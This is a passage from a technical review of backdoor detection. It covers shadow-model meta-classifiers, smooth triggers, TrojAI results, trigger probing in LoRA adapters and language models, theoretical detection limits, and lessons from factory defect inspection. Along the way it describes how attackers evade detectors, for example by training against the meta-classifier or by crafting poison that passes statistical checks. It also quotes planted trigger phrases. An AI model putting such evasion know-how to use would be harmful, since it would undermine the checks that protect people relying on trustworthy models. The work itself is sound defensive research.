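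The defender needs the suspect model's outputs but not its weights or training data. In the tests, the defender had 2% of the original training set and the attacker had 50%. The shadow models were therefore poor classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the clean ones were 39% accurate, compared with 61% for the clean models being judged. Preparing the detector for handwritten digits took about 14 hours on one graphics card, and it could then judge a model in about three milliseconds.

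### One formula for patches and blends

All the simulated image triggers come from one formula:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·((1 − α)t + αx)

Here x is the clean image and x′ is the same image with the trigger. The mask m is 1 at every pixel the trigger covers and 0 elsewhere. The pattern t holds the trigger's pixel values, and α is its transparency, from 0 (opaque) to 1 (invisible). The multiplication is pixel by pixel. The attacker also changes the label to a chosen target class.

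Where m is 0, x′ = x and the image is unchanged. A patch has m = 1 in a small square and α = 0, so the square shows the pattern t. A blend has m = 1 everywhere, so x′ = (1 − α)t + αx. With α = 0.9, for example, a grey pixel of 0.5 under a white part of the pattern becomes 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

For the shadow models, Xu and colleagues drew these values at random. About 80% of the image triggers were squares between 2×2 and 5×5 pixels. A quarter of the squares were opaque, and the rest had a transparency between 0.5 and 0.8. The other 20% of triggers covered the whole image with a transparency between 0.8 and 0.95. Each pixel of the pattern had its own random value, so the whole-image triggers blended in noise rather than a second picture. They also chose the target class and the share of poisoned data, from 5% to 50%, at random.

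### What the simulated backdoors add

Xu and colleagues also tried a one-class version, which uses the same kind of meta-classifier and tuned queries but is trained only on clean shadow models. The table compares the AUROC of the two versions on images, speech, electricity records and text. For speech and electricity data, a patch replaces a stretch of the signal, and for text the attacker inserts one or two words.

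| Task and trigger | With simulated backdoors | Clean models only |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, patch | 0.998 | 0.616 |
| Handwritten digits, blend | 1.000 | 0.5 or below |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 0.920 | 0.640 |
| CIFAR-10, blend | 0.955 | 0.738 |
| Spoken commands, patch | 0.999 | 0.875 |
| Spoken commands, blend | 0.998 | 0.859 |
| Electricity use, patch | 0.981 | 0.944 |
| Electricity use, blend | 1.000 | 1.000 |
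| Film reviews, inserted words | 0.892 | 0.5 or below |

The simulated backdoors helped in every test but one, where both versions were almost perfect. The version trained only on clean models did no better than guessing on digits with a blended trigger and on film reviews. Xu and colleagues could not explain why this version worked on some tasks and failed on others. A better way of learning from clean models might narrow the gap.

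The stand-ins in these tests were imperfect mainly because the shadow models were weak. The shadow models' triggers came from nearly the same random process as the test triggers, although Xu and colleagues removed exact duplicates. Testing whether less faithful stand-ins also help requires attacks from outside that process.

### How unforeseen were the unforeseen attacks?

Xu and colleagues tested several kinds of attack that they had left out of the simulation. The table gives the AUROC of the version with simulated backdoors.

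| Held-out attack | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Five new shapes, such as a heart, a diagonal and a watermark | 0.967 to 0.999 | 0.894 to 0.976 |
| One pixel in each corner | 1.000 | 0.970 |
| All-to-all relabelling | 1.000 | 0.986 |
| Changed parameters | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Latent backdoor | 0.991 | 0.928 |

In all-to-all relabelling, the trigger moves every class to the next one, so a 3 becomes a 4 and a 4 becomes a 5. The simulated attacks always had a single target class. In the changed-parameters attack, the attacker takes a finished model, computes a pattern that suits it, and retrains it on images reconstructed from the model, without ever touching the original training data. A latent backdoor stays inactive until the victim adapts the model to a new task.

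These are good results, but the altered images in all of these tests still fit the formula for x′. A heart or a diagonal is just another mask m, and Xu and colleagues filled the five new shapes with random pixel values, as in training. All-to-all relabelling changes only the label. The other two attacks plant the backdoor differently, but their triggers are small patches, between 4×4 and 8×8 pixels, with a computed pattern t.

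Xu and colleagues argue that the new shapes were a hard test because they change many pixels, whereas the simulated patterns change at most a 5×5 block of pixels. That limit applies only to the simulated patches. A fifth of the simulated triggers covered the whole image, so the meta-classifier had also learned from large triggers.

A warped image does not fit the formula, because each pixel of x′ depends only on the same pixel of x, and warping moves content between pixels. An input-dependent trigger would need a different pattern t for each image. Colour quantisation rounds pixel values, which no fixed mixture of x and t can do. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their formula does not cover every backdoor and suggest extending it when a new kind appears. That would help against later uses of a new attack but not its first use.

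The tests do show that the detector can work on backdoors that are planted in new ways or have new effects on the label. On the two attacks that leave the original training data alone, the clean-only version scored 0.5 or below in three of four tests, and 0.988 in the fourth, the latent backdoor on digits. These results support the claim that imperfect stand-ins are more useful than none better than the main comparison does, because here the simulation differed from the real attack in an important way.

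Changes in the models and data mattered more than changes in the shape of the patch. When Xu and colleagues trained shadow models on Tiny ImageNet instead of CIFAR-10, the AUROC for patches on CIFAR-10 models fell from 0.920 to 0.834. In another experiment, they tested dog-versus-cat classifiers whose architectures none of the shadow models used. The AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.90, but they tested only 16 clean and 16 backdoored networks for each architecture.

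An attacker who knows the queries and the meta-classifier's weights can defeat the basic method by adding the meta-classifier's score to the training loss. The resulting backdoored model always passes. Xu and colleagues responded by giving the meta-classifier new random weights for each use and tuning only the queries. Against an attacker who knew the procedure but not the weights, this version averaged 0.89 over the nine tasks. Its lowest score was 0.756, for blends on CIFAR-10.

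### A smooth trigger reverses the scores

Zeng and colleagues tested the same method on models backdoored with their smooth trigger. The AUROC was 0.0776, and it rose to 0.694 after they added smooth triggers to the simulated attacks.

The formula itself is probably not to blame. To apply the smooth pattern r, Zeng and colleagues add a multiple λr to the image and rescale the result so that its values run from 0 to 1. If the lowest and highest values before rescaling are a and b, then

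x′ = (x + λr − a) / (b − a).

When b − a is greater than 1, this is a blend with transparency α = 1/(b − a) and a smooth pattern t. For instance, if the values ran from 0 to 1.1, α would be about 0.91, within the range Xu and colleagues used for their simulated blends. The fit is only approximate because a and b can differ from image to image.

The larger difference is how the two teams chose the pattern. Xu and colleagues gave every pixel an independent random value, which spreads a pattern's energy evenly over all frequencies. This process could in principle produce a smooth pattern, but in practice it never would. A simulation can therefore include an attack among its possible patterns without ever producing an example that resembles it. Zeng and colleagues did not test this explanation. One test would be to blur the random patterns before training the shadow models and leave everything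 else unchanged.

An AUROC of 0.0776 is far below the 0.5 expected by chance. Backdoored models outscored clean ones in fewer than 8% of pairs, so the meta-classifier separated the two groups well but ranked them in the wrong order. Reversing its scores would give an AUROC of 0.922.

A defender could use this only if they already knew that the trigger was smooth. Reversing the scores for every model would lower the AUROC for CIFAR-10 patches from 0.920 to 0.080. In use, the detector would be worse than a coin toss, because it would rate the backdoored models as safer than the clean ones.

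The reversal has several possible explanations. The tuned queries contain small local patterns, and a network that has learned a smooth trigger may react to these even less than a clean network does. The two groups of models may also have differed in some other way, such as how long they trained. The reversal could also be due to chance if there were very few models. Zeng and colleagues call the test a small case study and do not give the number. With ten models in each group, random guessing would score between about 0.24 and 0.76 in 95% of tests, so chance would be an unlikely explanation for 0.0776. With three in each group, random guessing would score 0.11 or less about one time in ten.

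The improved score of 0.694 is still far below the 0.955 that Xu and colleagues reported for blends on CIFAR-10, even though smooth triggers were no longer new to the detector. Zeng and colleagues also report a "detection accuracy" of only 42.85%. If this is the share of all models judged correctly, and the test had equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, the threshold was so badly placed that random guessing would have done better. If it is the share of backdoored models caught, the detector missed more than half of them.

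### A competition with new attacks in each round

The largest body of evidence on judging whole models comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA announced in 2019. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes its results. In a series of rounds, the organisers built clean and backdoored models, gave the competing teams some to train on, and scored the teams' detectors on hidden ones. The training models served as simulated attacks, although some detectors reconstructed the trigger instead of learning from examples.

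The organisers ran the detectors from three image-classification rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on the models from all three. They measured errors with cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily. A detector that always gives a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69, and a team had to get below about 0.35 to beat a round.

| Detectors built for | Results on the other rounds |
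|---|---|
| August 2020 | The two best teams did a little better than the rest on December's models. One did poorly on February's, and the other carried over slightly. |
| December 2020 | One team did well on its own round but poorly on both others. Another had several detectors that also worked on August's models. None did well on February's. |
| February 2021 | One team did well on its own round but not on the earlier ones. Another had detectors that did well on August's models and reasonably on December's. |

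In the last result, one team's detectors worked on a wider range of models with each round, but the team had already seen models from the earlier rounds when it built its later detectors. Reese and colleagues count this as a success. Running an old detector on a newer round is a fairer test of transfer, and no detector from August or December did well on February's models.

The organisers also checked for overfitting within the February round by comparing scores on the training models with scores on two hidden sets. One team's second, third and fourth entries scored very well on the training models but poorly on the hidden ones. Its fifth did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and it beat the round. Another team's last entry showed the same trade-off. Teams could submit repeatedly to one of the hidden sets, but scores on it were not much better than scores on the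 set held in reserve, so the teams had apparently not tuned their detectors to the leaderboard.

### Good averages, badly missed triggers

In a separate analysis, the organisers examined which features of a model made detectors fail. They included only the better detectors, usually those with an AUROC of at least 0.85 and a cross-entropy below 0.5. In several language rounds, these detectors did badly on particular types of trigger. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

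| Round | Trigger type | Models with this trigger | All other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named-entity recognition, May 2021 | "word1" | 47.1 | 90.0 |
| Question answering, September 2021 | Phrase | 76.7 | 88.9 |
| Mixed language tasks, January 2022 | "NERPhrase" | 32.1 | 85.9 |
| Mixed language tasks, January 2022 | "ScPhrase" | 65.6 | 84.8 |

Every model with a trigger is backdoored, so 32.1% is a detection rate, and the detectors passed about two thirds of the models with that phrase trigger as clean. "All other models" includes clean ones, which could make the comparison misleading. But in the same analysis, the detectors were right about 87% of the time on backdoored models with any other trigger, in both the May 2021 and January 2022 rounds, so the gaps are real differences between triggers.

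The published margin of 4.5 points understates the uncertainty in the 32.1% figure. It assumes that all 414 verdicts are independent, but they came from 25 detectors judging what must have been about 17 models, so a few unusual models could have changed the result considerably. The "word1" figure is based on 48 models, a quarter of the backdoored ones in its round.

If the training models contained the same mix of triggers, which seems likely, the detectors missed these types even after training on examples of them. Rarity could explain the misses on the phrase trigger but not on "word1", which was common, because a detector can miss about 17 of some 200 backdoored models without lowering its average much.

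The pattern does not hold in every round. In the question-answering round of August 2023, trigger settings shifted accuracy by no more than two percentage points. Accuracy varied far more with the suspect model's architecture, from 74% on Tiny RoBERTa models to 88% on the others. The detectors therefore handled the triggers in that round about equally well, but this does not show how they would handle triggers that the organisers did not include.

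In the image round of September 2022, accuracy was more than 20 points lower on backdoored models whose triggers were all coloured polygons (a kind of patch) than on those with at least one Instagram-style filter (which changes the colours of an image). So patches, the easiest kind of trigger to simulate, were harder to detect than filters.

Results varied most for large language models. In April 2024, two teams reached an AUROC of 1.00, but that round had only 12 models. In October 2024, no detector reached 0.6 on models trained to follow instructions.

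### Probing language models with invented triggers

A defender can also skip the shadow models and try invented triggers directly on the suspect model. If one causes the harmful behaviour, the model probably has a backdoor. Whether this works depends on how close an invented trigger must be to the real one, and two studies from 2026 suggest it must be very close.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) studied adapters, small files of extra weights that people download to specialise a language model. The adapters classified prompts as harmless or as prompt injections. Lelle poisoned their training data so that they would classify any prompt beginning "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" as harmless. In most runs, 25 poisoned examples were enough for the attack to work every time.

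Lelle then tried other prefixes on the adapters. References to any RFC, a type of internet standards document, set off the backdoor 96% of the time on average. References to other standards, in the same format, did so only 17% of the time. The model had learned to respond to the token "RFC" (a token is a word or piece of a word) rather than to the general citation format. A defender who guessed that the trigger was a citation would still need to guess which kind.

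Lelle's detector combines the probes' average success rate with a measure of whether any probe stands out from the rest. When some probes shared tokens with the trigger, the AUROC on 34 adapters was 1.000. When none did, it was about 0.92, and the detector caught 83% to 87% of the backdoored adapters with no false alarms. The partial response to other citations may explain why unrelated probes worked as well as they did.

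Other models and triggers behaved differently. An adapter for a small Llama model learned the word "per" instead of "RFC", and responded to almost any prefix that began with "per". With the trigger "system override authorized by admin token A7X", the backdoor responded to none of the other categories of probe, and the search for a probe that stood out found none. The defender cannot know in advance which part of a trigger a model will learn, so a probe set has to include many candidates.

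Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) worked on a larger scale in *ToxScreen*, with about 800 backdoored language models. Their most successful method tried about 24,000 random tokens on some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the harmful behaviour. The planted trigger ranked clearly above the other tokens wherever the backdoor was effective.

However, the researchers put the real trigger in the list. They also inserted every candidate at the position used in the poisoned data, which a real defender would not know. The experiment shows that a defender could recognise the trigger after trying it, but not that they would find it. It also suggests that random tokens are poor stand-ins, because the real trigger would not have stood out if many of them had set off the backdoor.

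A defender could try the whole vocabulary to find a one-token trigger such as "pls", which Hughes and colleagues used in many of their models. Even their shorter list required about 3.6 million responses per model. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion two-token triggers, and the benchmark includes longer phrases such as "the year is 2027". In some of its models, the trigger is a writing style or the mention of a particular person, so there may be no fixed string to find.

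Three more sophisticated search methods, which used the model's gradients to construct a trigger, never recovered the planted one. Instead, they found general jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model comply with harmful requests whether or not it has a backdoor.

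## What would transfer to an unseen kind of trigger require?

Transfer depends on whether the new trigger produces the kind of pictures the detector has learned to flag, so a synthetic trigger can be useful without looking like a real attack. The frequency detector caught colour quantisation, which resembles none of its training edits, but missed warping.

### What an ideal detector flags

Suppose a defender has unlimited clean pictures, unlimited stand-ins and a perfect learning method. For any picture x, let c(x) be its probability density among clean pictures and s(x) its density among stand-ins. The best detector flags x if the ratio s(x)/c(x) exceeds a threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other rule catches more stand-ins at the same false alarm rate.

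This rule divides all possible pictures into a flagged region and the rest. Real triggers have no influence on the region's boundary. The detection rate for a new trigger family is the share of its pictures that fall in the flagged region.

A simple example uses one measurement, the energy at high frequencies. Let clean pictures follow N(0, 1), a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let stand-ins follow N(4, 1). The ratio is then

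s(x)/c(x) = exp(−(x − 4)²/2) / exp(−x²/2) = exp(4x − 8),

which is greater than 1 when x is greater than 2. The detector therefore flags every picture with a value above 2. The table compares it with the best detector that anyone could build from the same measurement, at the same false alarm rate, if they knew the trigger family in advance.

| Pictures | Distribution | Flagged after training on stand-ins | Flagged by the best possible detector |
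|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | N(0, 1) | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Stand-ins | N(4, 1) | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Faint triggers | N(0.5, 1) | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Low-energy triggers | N(−3, 1) | 3 in 10 million | 84.1% |

The detector misses nearly all of both new families, but for different reasons. The faint triggers overlap so much with clean pictures that even a detector designed for them would do no better. The low-energy triggers are easy to tell from clean pictures, but training on the stand-ins led the detector to treat low energy as safe. Warping is closer to the low-energy case because it tends to remove high frequencies.

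### Triggers that nobody could find

The total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the largest difference, over all possible regions, between the share of one distribution in the region and the share of the other. Since a detector's flagged region is one such region,

detection rate ≤ false alarm rate + total variation distance.

The distance from clean pictures is 0.20 for the faint triggers and 0.87 for the low-energy ones. At a 2.3% false-alarm rate, no detector using this measurement could catch more than about 22% of the faint triggers, and the table shows that the true maximum is lower.

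*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) applies the same limit to whole training sets. Even a detector given the exact distributions of clean and poisoned training sets would have an average error of at least ½ − ½TV, where TV is the total variation distance between those distributions.

A trigger that is faint in one measurement may be obvious in another. Every detector that examines only the input is limited by the distance between clean and triggered pictures, each taken as a whole, and a successful backdoor cannot make that distance small. The victim model's output depends only on the picture, so the pictures it assigns to the attacker's class form a region. The share of triggered pictures in that region is the attack success rate. The share of clean pictures from other classes in that region must be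 low, or the model's owner would notice the errors.

Zeng and colleagues tested a smooth trigger on German traffic signs, and the attack succeeded on 97.86% of triggered signs. The backdoored model classified 97.42% of clean signs correctly, so it misclassified at most about 3% of clean signs from other classes as the attacker's class. The total variation distance between triggered signs and those clean signs is therefore at least about 0.95, however natural the triggered signs look.

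The same reasoning applies even when the trigger is an everyday object. Suppose the trigger is a pair of glasses, 40% of people in clean photographs wear similar ones, and triggered photographs look like any other photograph with glasses. A detector with a false alarm rate of 2% could then catch only 5% of the attacks. But the victim model would also misclassify most of the harmless people who wear glasses, so ordinary testing would expose the problem. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore needs a rare object. If 1% of people wear it, a detector could catch every attack with a false alarm rate of 1%, provided someone knew which object to look for.

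The argument applies to inputs that activate a backdoor in an already trained model. Poisoned training images can be harder to detect, because an attacker can make the trigger fainter during training than when activating the backdoor.

### Triggers that better training data would reveal

A detector without information about a trigger can miss it, even if the trigger is easy to separate from clean pictures. Pichler and colleagues proved a general version of this. They considered only attacks whose poisoned data differ greatly from clean data, and they gave the detector the exact clean distribution. If the number of possible pictures is infinite, then for every detector there is some clean distribution and some attack against which it does no better than guessing.

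Pixels in real pictures can take only a finite number of values, but there are so many combinations that this limit hardly helps. For pictures the size of those in CIFAR-10, a detector would need at least 10^3697 training pictures to guarantee an average error of 10% or less against every attack with a distance of at least 0.999. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the minimum is about 10 training examples.

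These are worst cases, and Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still work when the defender's assumptions about the attack are right.

### A bound that the defender cannot calculate

Research on domain adaptation, which studies models trained on one kind of data and used on another, has a well-known formula for the risk. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, call the training data the source, S, and the new data the target, T. Here the source is clean pictures and stand-ins, and the target is clean pictures and real triggers. Apart from a term for estimating from finite samples, their bound for a detector h is

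ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ.

- ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the shares of source and target pictures that the detector misjudges.
- d(S, T) is the divergence between the two sets of pictures. Take any two detectors of the type under consideration and measure how often they disagree on source pictures and on target pictures. The divergence is twice the largest possible gap between those two rates.
- λ is the lowest total of source error and target error that any single detector of this type can achieve.

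For the low-energy triggers, suppose half of the pictures in each domain are clean. The detector's source error is 2.3%. Half the divergence is 50%, because the altered halves of the two domains barely overlap. If detectors can only flag everything above a single cut-off, λ is 53%, since no cut-off catches both families. These three terms add up to more than 100%, so the bound is useless.

If a detector can use two cut-offs to flag both very low and very high values, λ falls to about 12%. The bound becomes 65%, and the true error is 51%. With this more flexible type of detector, a good rule now exists, but training on the stand-ins still does not favor it.

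The bound can also be far above the true error. For a family at N(3, 1), close to the stand-ins, the bound is 31% and the true error is 9%.

A defender facing an unknown attack can calculate only the first term. Ben-David and colleagues estimate the divergence by training a classifier to tell source pictures from target pictures. This requires target pictures but not their labels, while calculating λ requires both.

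A defender with a suspect training set has unlabelled target pictures, but the formula still helps little. If 1% of the set is poisoned, a detector that flags nothing has an error of only 1%, so the bound is useful only if it is below 1%. With 50,000 pictures from each domain and 95% confidence, the finite-sample term alone is about 9 percentage points, even for a detector with a single cut-off. It would be much larger for a neural network.

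### Smooth triggers as a test of the theory

The theory predicts that the detector will miss many smooth triggers, because all five training edits tend to add high frequencies or sharp edges. Zeng and colleagues' smooth triggers could test this prediction.

On German traffic signs, the original detector caught little more than half of the pictures with one strong smooth trigger, compared with at least 92% for every earlier trigger. Zeng and colleagues then trained it further on pictures with that same trigger. They also reported F1 scores, from which we can work out the false alarm rate, F. If the test set was half clean, then

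F = 2D/F1 − 1 − D,

where D is the detection rate.

| Detector | Detection rate | F1 | Implied false alarm rate | Attack success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.3% | 0.664 | 11.3% | 41.0% |
| Retrained on the smooth trigger | 85.5% | 0.863 | 12.7% | 13.3% |

Detection rose by 30 points and false alarms by little more than one, so the retrained detector had learned something new about the pictures rather than just flagging more of them overall. The difference between its detection and false-alarm rates shows that the total variation distance is at least 0.73, which is consistent with the higher minimum of 0.95 calculated from the attack's success. The pictures were detectable, and the original detector had missed them because of its training data.

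This experiment does not test transfer, because the training and test pictures had the same trigger. The two CIFAR-10 experiments mentioned earlier do.

| Further training on | Result on the same trigger | Result on other smooth triggers |
|---|---|---|
| One simple low-pass pattern | 95.67% accuracy | Failed to detect them |
| The strong smooth trigger | 82.49% accuracy | Caught 89.37% of simple low-pass patterns on average |

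The simple patterns were weaker attacks. Five of them had an average success rate of 75.54%, compared with 97.25% for the strong trigger. The 89.37% figure may therefore cover only about five patterns.

Adding one example of a missing family to the training set is clearly not enough to cover the family.

The better result in the second row may have come with many more false alarms. Filtering reduced the strong trigger's success rate to 19.72%, so the detector caught roughly 80% of the working triggers. If half the test set was clean, an accuracy of 82.49% implies a false alarm rate of about 15%, up from 2.3% for the original CIFAR-10 detector. This estimate is rough, but the same method comes within three points of both reported detection rates on traffic signs.

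A 15% false alarm rate is too low to explain an 89% detection rate, so the detector must have learned something that the smooth patterns share. A fair comparison of the two training sets would set both detectors to the same false alarm rate, but Zeng and colleagues did not report such a comparison.

### Do the examples nearest to clean pictures fix the boundary?

Zeng and colleagues explain the difference with an idea from support vector machines, an older type of classifier. Such a classifier's boundary depends only on the training examples closest to it, called support vectors. If the strong smooth trigger produces pictures very close to clean ones, a boundary that separates these two groups will also correctly classify triggered pictures that lie farther from the clean ones.

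In the one-measurement example, training on faint triggers helps a detector catch stronger triggers that shift the measurement in the same direction, but not triggers that shift it in the opposite direction. A detector trained on the faint triggers at N(0.5, 1) would flag every picture above 0.25. It would catch more than 99.9% of pictures at N(4, 1), although none were in its training data, but it would still miss more than 99.9% of the low-energy triggers. It would also flag 40% of clean pictures.

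If a detector uses a single measurement, training it on fainter examples has exactly the same effect as lowering its threshold. Such training really improves a detector only by changing which measurements it relies on, which can happen when there are thousands of them.

To support their explanation, Zeng and colleagues used the weights in the detector's last layer to pick one clean picture to represent all the others. They measured the average distance from it to the pictures with each filtered trigger. Pictures with the strong smooth trigger were the closest, at 4.3589.

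That figure fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it. Zeng and colleagues did not publish the other distances, so the runner-up could have been at 4.4 or at 40. They also measured from only one clean picture, but a boundary depends on how widely the clean pictures spread. Distance doesn't show direction either, so two triggers can be equally far from the clean pictures but on opposite sides of them.

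Other explanations are plausible. A network can recognise a simple pattern by its exact shape, which doesn't help it recognise any other pattern. The strong trigger was harder to recognise (82.49% accuracy), so the network may have had to rely on more general signs of editing. The strong trigger may also have contained a wider mixture of slow waves.

Researchers could test the explanation by fading the simple patterns until they were as close to clean pictures as the strong trigger is, then training a detector on them. If the explanation is right, the faded patterns should transfer as well as the strong trigger does at the same false alarm rate.

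### What factory inspection has learned about artificial defects

Engineers who build inspection systems face a similar problem. They have many pictures of good products but few of defective ones, so they often make artificial defects by erasing, pasting or distorting parts of the good pictures. Unlike backdoor researchers, they have repeatedly measured how closely the artificial defects must match real ones.

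Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2022) ran three types of detector on 420 tasks in *Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter*. In some tasks they created the test anomalies, so they knew exactly how well the training edits matched the anomalies. The table gives the AUROC on CIFAR-10 for DeepSAD, a detector that learns to place normal pictures near a central point and edited ones far from it.

| Training edit | Test: erased patch | Test: upside-down picture | Test: inverted colours |
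|---|---|---|---|
| Erased patch | 0.999 | 0.580 | 0.556 |
| Upside-down picture | 0.727 | 0.876 | 0.731 |
| Inverted colours | 0.674 | 0.659 | 0.973 |

Each detector worked best on the kind of anomaly it was trained on. The one trained on erased patches was almost perfect on patches and little better than chance on everything else. The frequency detector's results on patches and warping were similar.

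Training a detector on poorly matched stand-ins can make it worse than training it on none. Yoo and colleagues compared DeepSAD, trained on normal pictures and edited copies that stood in for anomalies, with a version trained only on normal pictures. When the test anomalies were pictures with inverted colours, four of the 13 kinds of edit clearly improved detection, five clearly worsened it and four made no clear difference. In another test, the normal pictures were aeroplanes and the stand-ins were rotated aeroplanes. Training on the stand-ins improved the detection of birds, frogs and deer but worsened that of cars and trucks, which the version trained only on normal pictures had detected easily.

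The low-energy triggers show how this can happen. A detector trained only on clean pictures might flag anything below −2 or above 2, which would catch 84% of the low-energy triggers with a false alarm rate of 4.6%. Training on stand-ins drawn from N(4, 1) halves the false alarm rate, but the detector then misses nearly all of the low-energy triggers.

#### Measuring the mismatch

The anomalies in the table above are also artificial. In *Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers*, Wahyudi, Paxton and colleagues (2026) used real defects, including damage to reusable containers. They trained a linear classifier on features from an existing image network, using either only artificial defects or a tenth of the real ones.

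To measure how well the artificial defects matched real ones, they also calculated the angle between the average shifts that the two kinds of defect cause in a picture's features. An angle of 0° means the shifts are in the same direction, and 90° means they are unrelated. For comparison, the last column gives the angle between two halves of the real defects.

| Pictures | AUROC, artificial defects only | AUROC, 10% of real defects | Angle, artificial to real | Angle, real to real |
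|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark textures | 0.995 | 0.994 | 42° | 15° |
| Benchmark objects | 0.87 | 0.89 | 65° | 37° |
| Containers | 0.70 | 0.88 | 73° | 23° |

If a detector measured only movement in the direction of the artificial defects, it would register 74% of a real defect's average shift when that shift is 42° away from that direction, but only 29% when it is 73° away.

Real defects also vary among themselves, so the fairest measure of mismatch is the gap between the two angles. The gap is 27° for textures, 28° for objects and 50° for containers. When the classifier used artificial defects, its AUROC barely fell for textures and objects but fell by 0.18 for containers. Three groups are too few to establish a rule, but researchers could easily measure the same gap for backdoor triggers. A large angle between warping and the frequency detector's training edits would support the explanation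 that warping moves pictures in a different direction from those edits.

A close match is not always necessary. Wahyudi and colleagues also tested three methods that use artificial defects to help model good products, rather than as examples of real defects. With the same type of random noise, these methods scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the containers, while the classifier scored 0.65. Replacing that noise with nine other types made no reliable difference. For such methods, the artificial defects may only need to differ from good products.

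*Learning Feature Encoder with Synthetic Anomalies for Weakly Supervised Graph Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports a similar result for networks of linked records. Artificial and real anomalies occupied different regions of a two-dimensional map of the learned features, yet training on the artificial ones still helped to detect the real ones. The map is limited evidence because reducing many dimensions to two can distort distances.

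#### Closing the gap

A few real examples can help a lot. In *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a detector trained on generated defects scored 0.66 on pictures of metal nuts because it confused the real defects with normal nuts. Adding one real example of each defect type raised the score to 0.84. A backdoor defender who recovers a poisoned picture should use it, but the experiment with the simple low-pass pattern suggests that the benefit may be limited to the trigger in that picture.

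*End-to-End Augmentation Hyperparameter Tuning for Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu, 2023) adjusts artificial defects automatically, using a collection of unlabelled pictures that includes real defects. The program changes the size and shape of an artificial patch until defect-free pictures and artificial defects together resemble the unlabelled collection. It scored 0.938 on discoloured carpets, compared with 0.716 for the best method without this tuning.

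However, it scored only 0.076 on carpets contaminated with metal, ranking most of them as more normal than good carpets. A detector trained without artificial defects scored 0.739. The adjustable patch can only darken a picture, which may be why no setting could imitate the metal.

A defender with a suspect training set could try the same approach, since the set contains the real trigger, but the signal would be faint if only one picture in a hundred were poisoned. A defender guarding against a future attack has no real trigger to tune to.

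Random anomalies can also fill the gaps between known ones. Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, give the example of a detector trained on healthy patients and patients with high blood pressure. It would classify a patient with dangerously low blood pressure as healthy, because such a value is rare among healthy patients but even rarer among the sick patients in its training data. They therefore add artificial patients spread evenly over the whole range of values, which improved results on five datasets.

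It works well in the one-measurement example. If half of the stand-ins follow N(4, 1) and the other half are spread evenly between −8 and 8, the ideal detector flags values below about −2.3 and above about 2. This detector catches 77% of the low-energy triggers, and the false alarm rate rises only from 2.3% to 3.6%.

A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. Pictures chosen evenly from all the possibilities look like television static, and practically none resembles a slightly warped photo of a dog. Yoo and colleagues (2022) note that the method needs an enormous number of samples in so many dimensions. A defender could instead spread the stand-ins over a few summary measurements, such as the energy in each of ten frequency bands, but this would help only with triggers that change those measurements.

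### Conditions for transfer

A detector can transfer only if the new trigger leaves a trace that the synthetic triggers also leave, in the same direction. Defenders should therefore choose edits for the variety of their traces, not their resemblance to known attacks. Blocks, noise and blends look very different from one another, but adding slight blurring to the set would cover losses of high-frequency energy as well as gains. *Anomaly Factory 3D* (2026) gives some support for variety, having found in experiments with three-dimensional objects that adding more types of artificial defect consistently improved detection. It also warns that defects too unlike the real ones may make detection worse.

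The stand-ins must also include weak forms of the trace. Yoo and colleagues tested detectors on erased patches averaging 19% of the picture's width. Training on patches of 10% to 40% improved detection, but training on patches of 60% or more made it worse than using no stand-ins. A defender who is unsure how strong a trigger will be should therefore include many small and faint edits, then check how they affect the false alarm rate.

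Clean training pictures need to be as varied as the pictures the detector will meet in use. Suppose a new camera adds enough noise to move the scores of clean pictures from N(0, 1) to N(1.5, 1). The false alarm rate at a threshold of 2 rises from 2.3% to 31%. Raising the threshold to 3.5 brings the rate back down, but the detector then catches only 69% of the stand-ins it was trained on. Some apparent failures of transfer may therefore come from changes in the clean pictures rather than from the trigger.

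Finally, removing the trace must have some drawback for the attacker. Pichler and colleagues show why, using a detector that reduces each training example to one number and checks whether the numbers are distributed as they would be in clean data. An attacker who knows how the detector calculates them can alter the examples without changing the numbers' distribution. In their demonstration, the detector found nothing suspicious in 150 examples, even though the attacker had poisoned them at a rate of 50%.

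High-frequency traces do not meet this condition. The backdoor with the strong smooth trigger lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 97.45% to 97.42% on German traffic signs, and from 85.50% to 84.54% on CIFAR-10. Simple low-pass patterns reduced clean accuracy more, to an average of 76.29% on CIFAR-10, but a skilled attacker could avoid that larger loss. The only trace that no attacker can remove is whatever the victim model responds to, and a detector that examines only the picture cannot determine what that is.

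## Do detectors that need no simulated triggers generalise better?

A defender who has the victim model can observe how it responds to an image instead of guessing what traces the trigger leaves. Such detectors have detected warping triggers, which the frequency detector missed in every retest. But they rely on assumptions about how backdoored models behave, and one of the best known did much worse when other researchers tested it.

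### Changing the picture and checking the label

STRIP (2019) overlays about 100 clean pictures on an input, one at a time, and flags the input if the model's predictions hardly change. This works only if the trigger remains effective under the overlay. When Xie and colleagues tested STRIP on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.991 for the BadNets patch but 0.471 for the Hello Kitty blend, which is itself a faint overlay.

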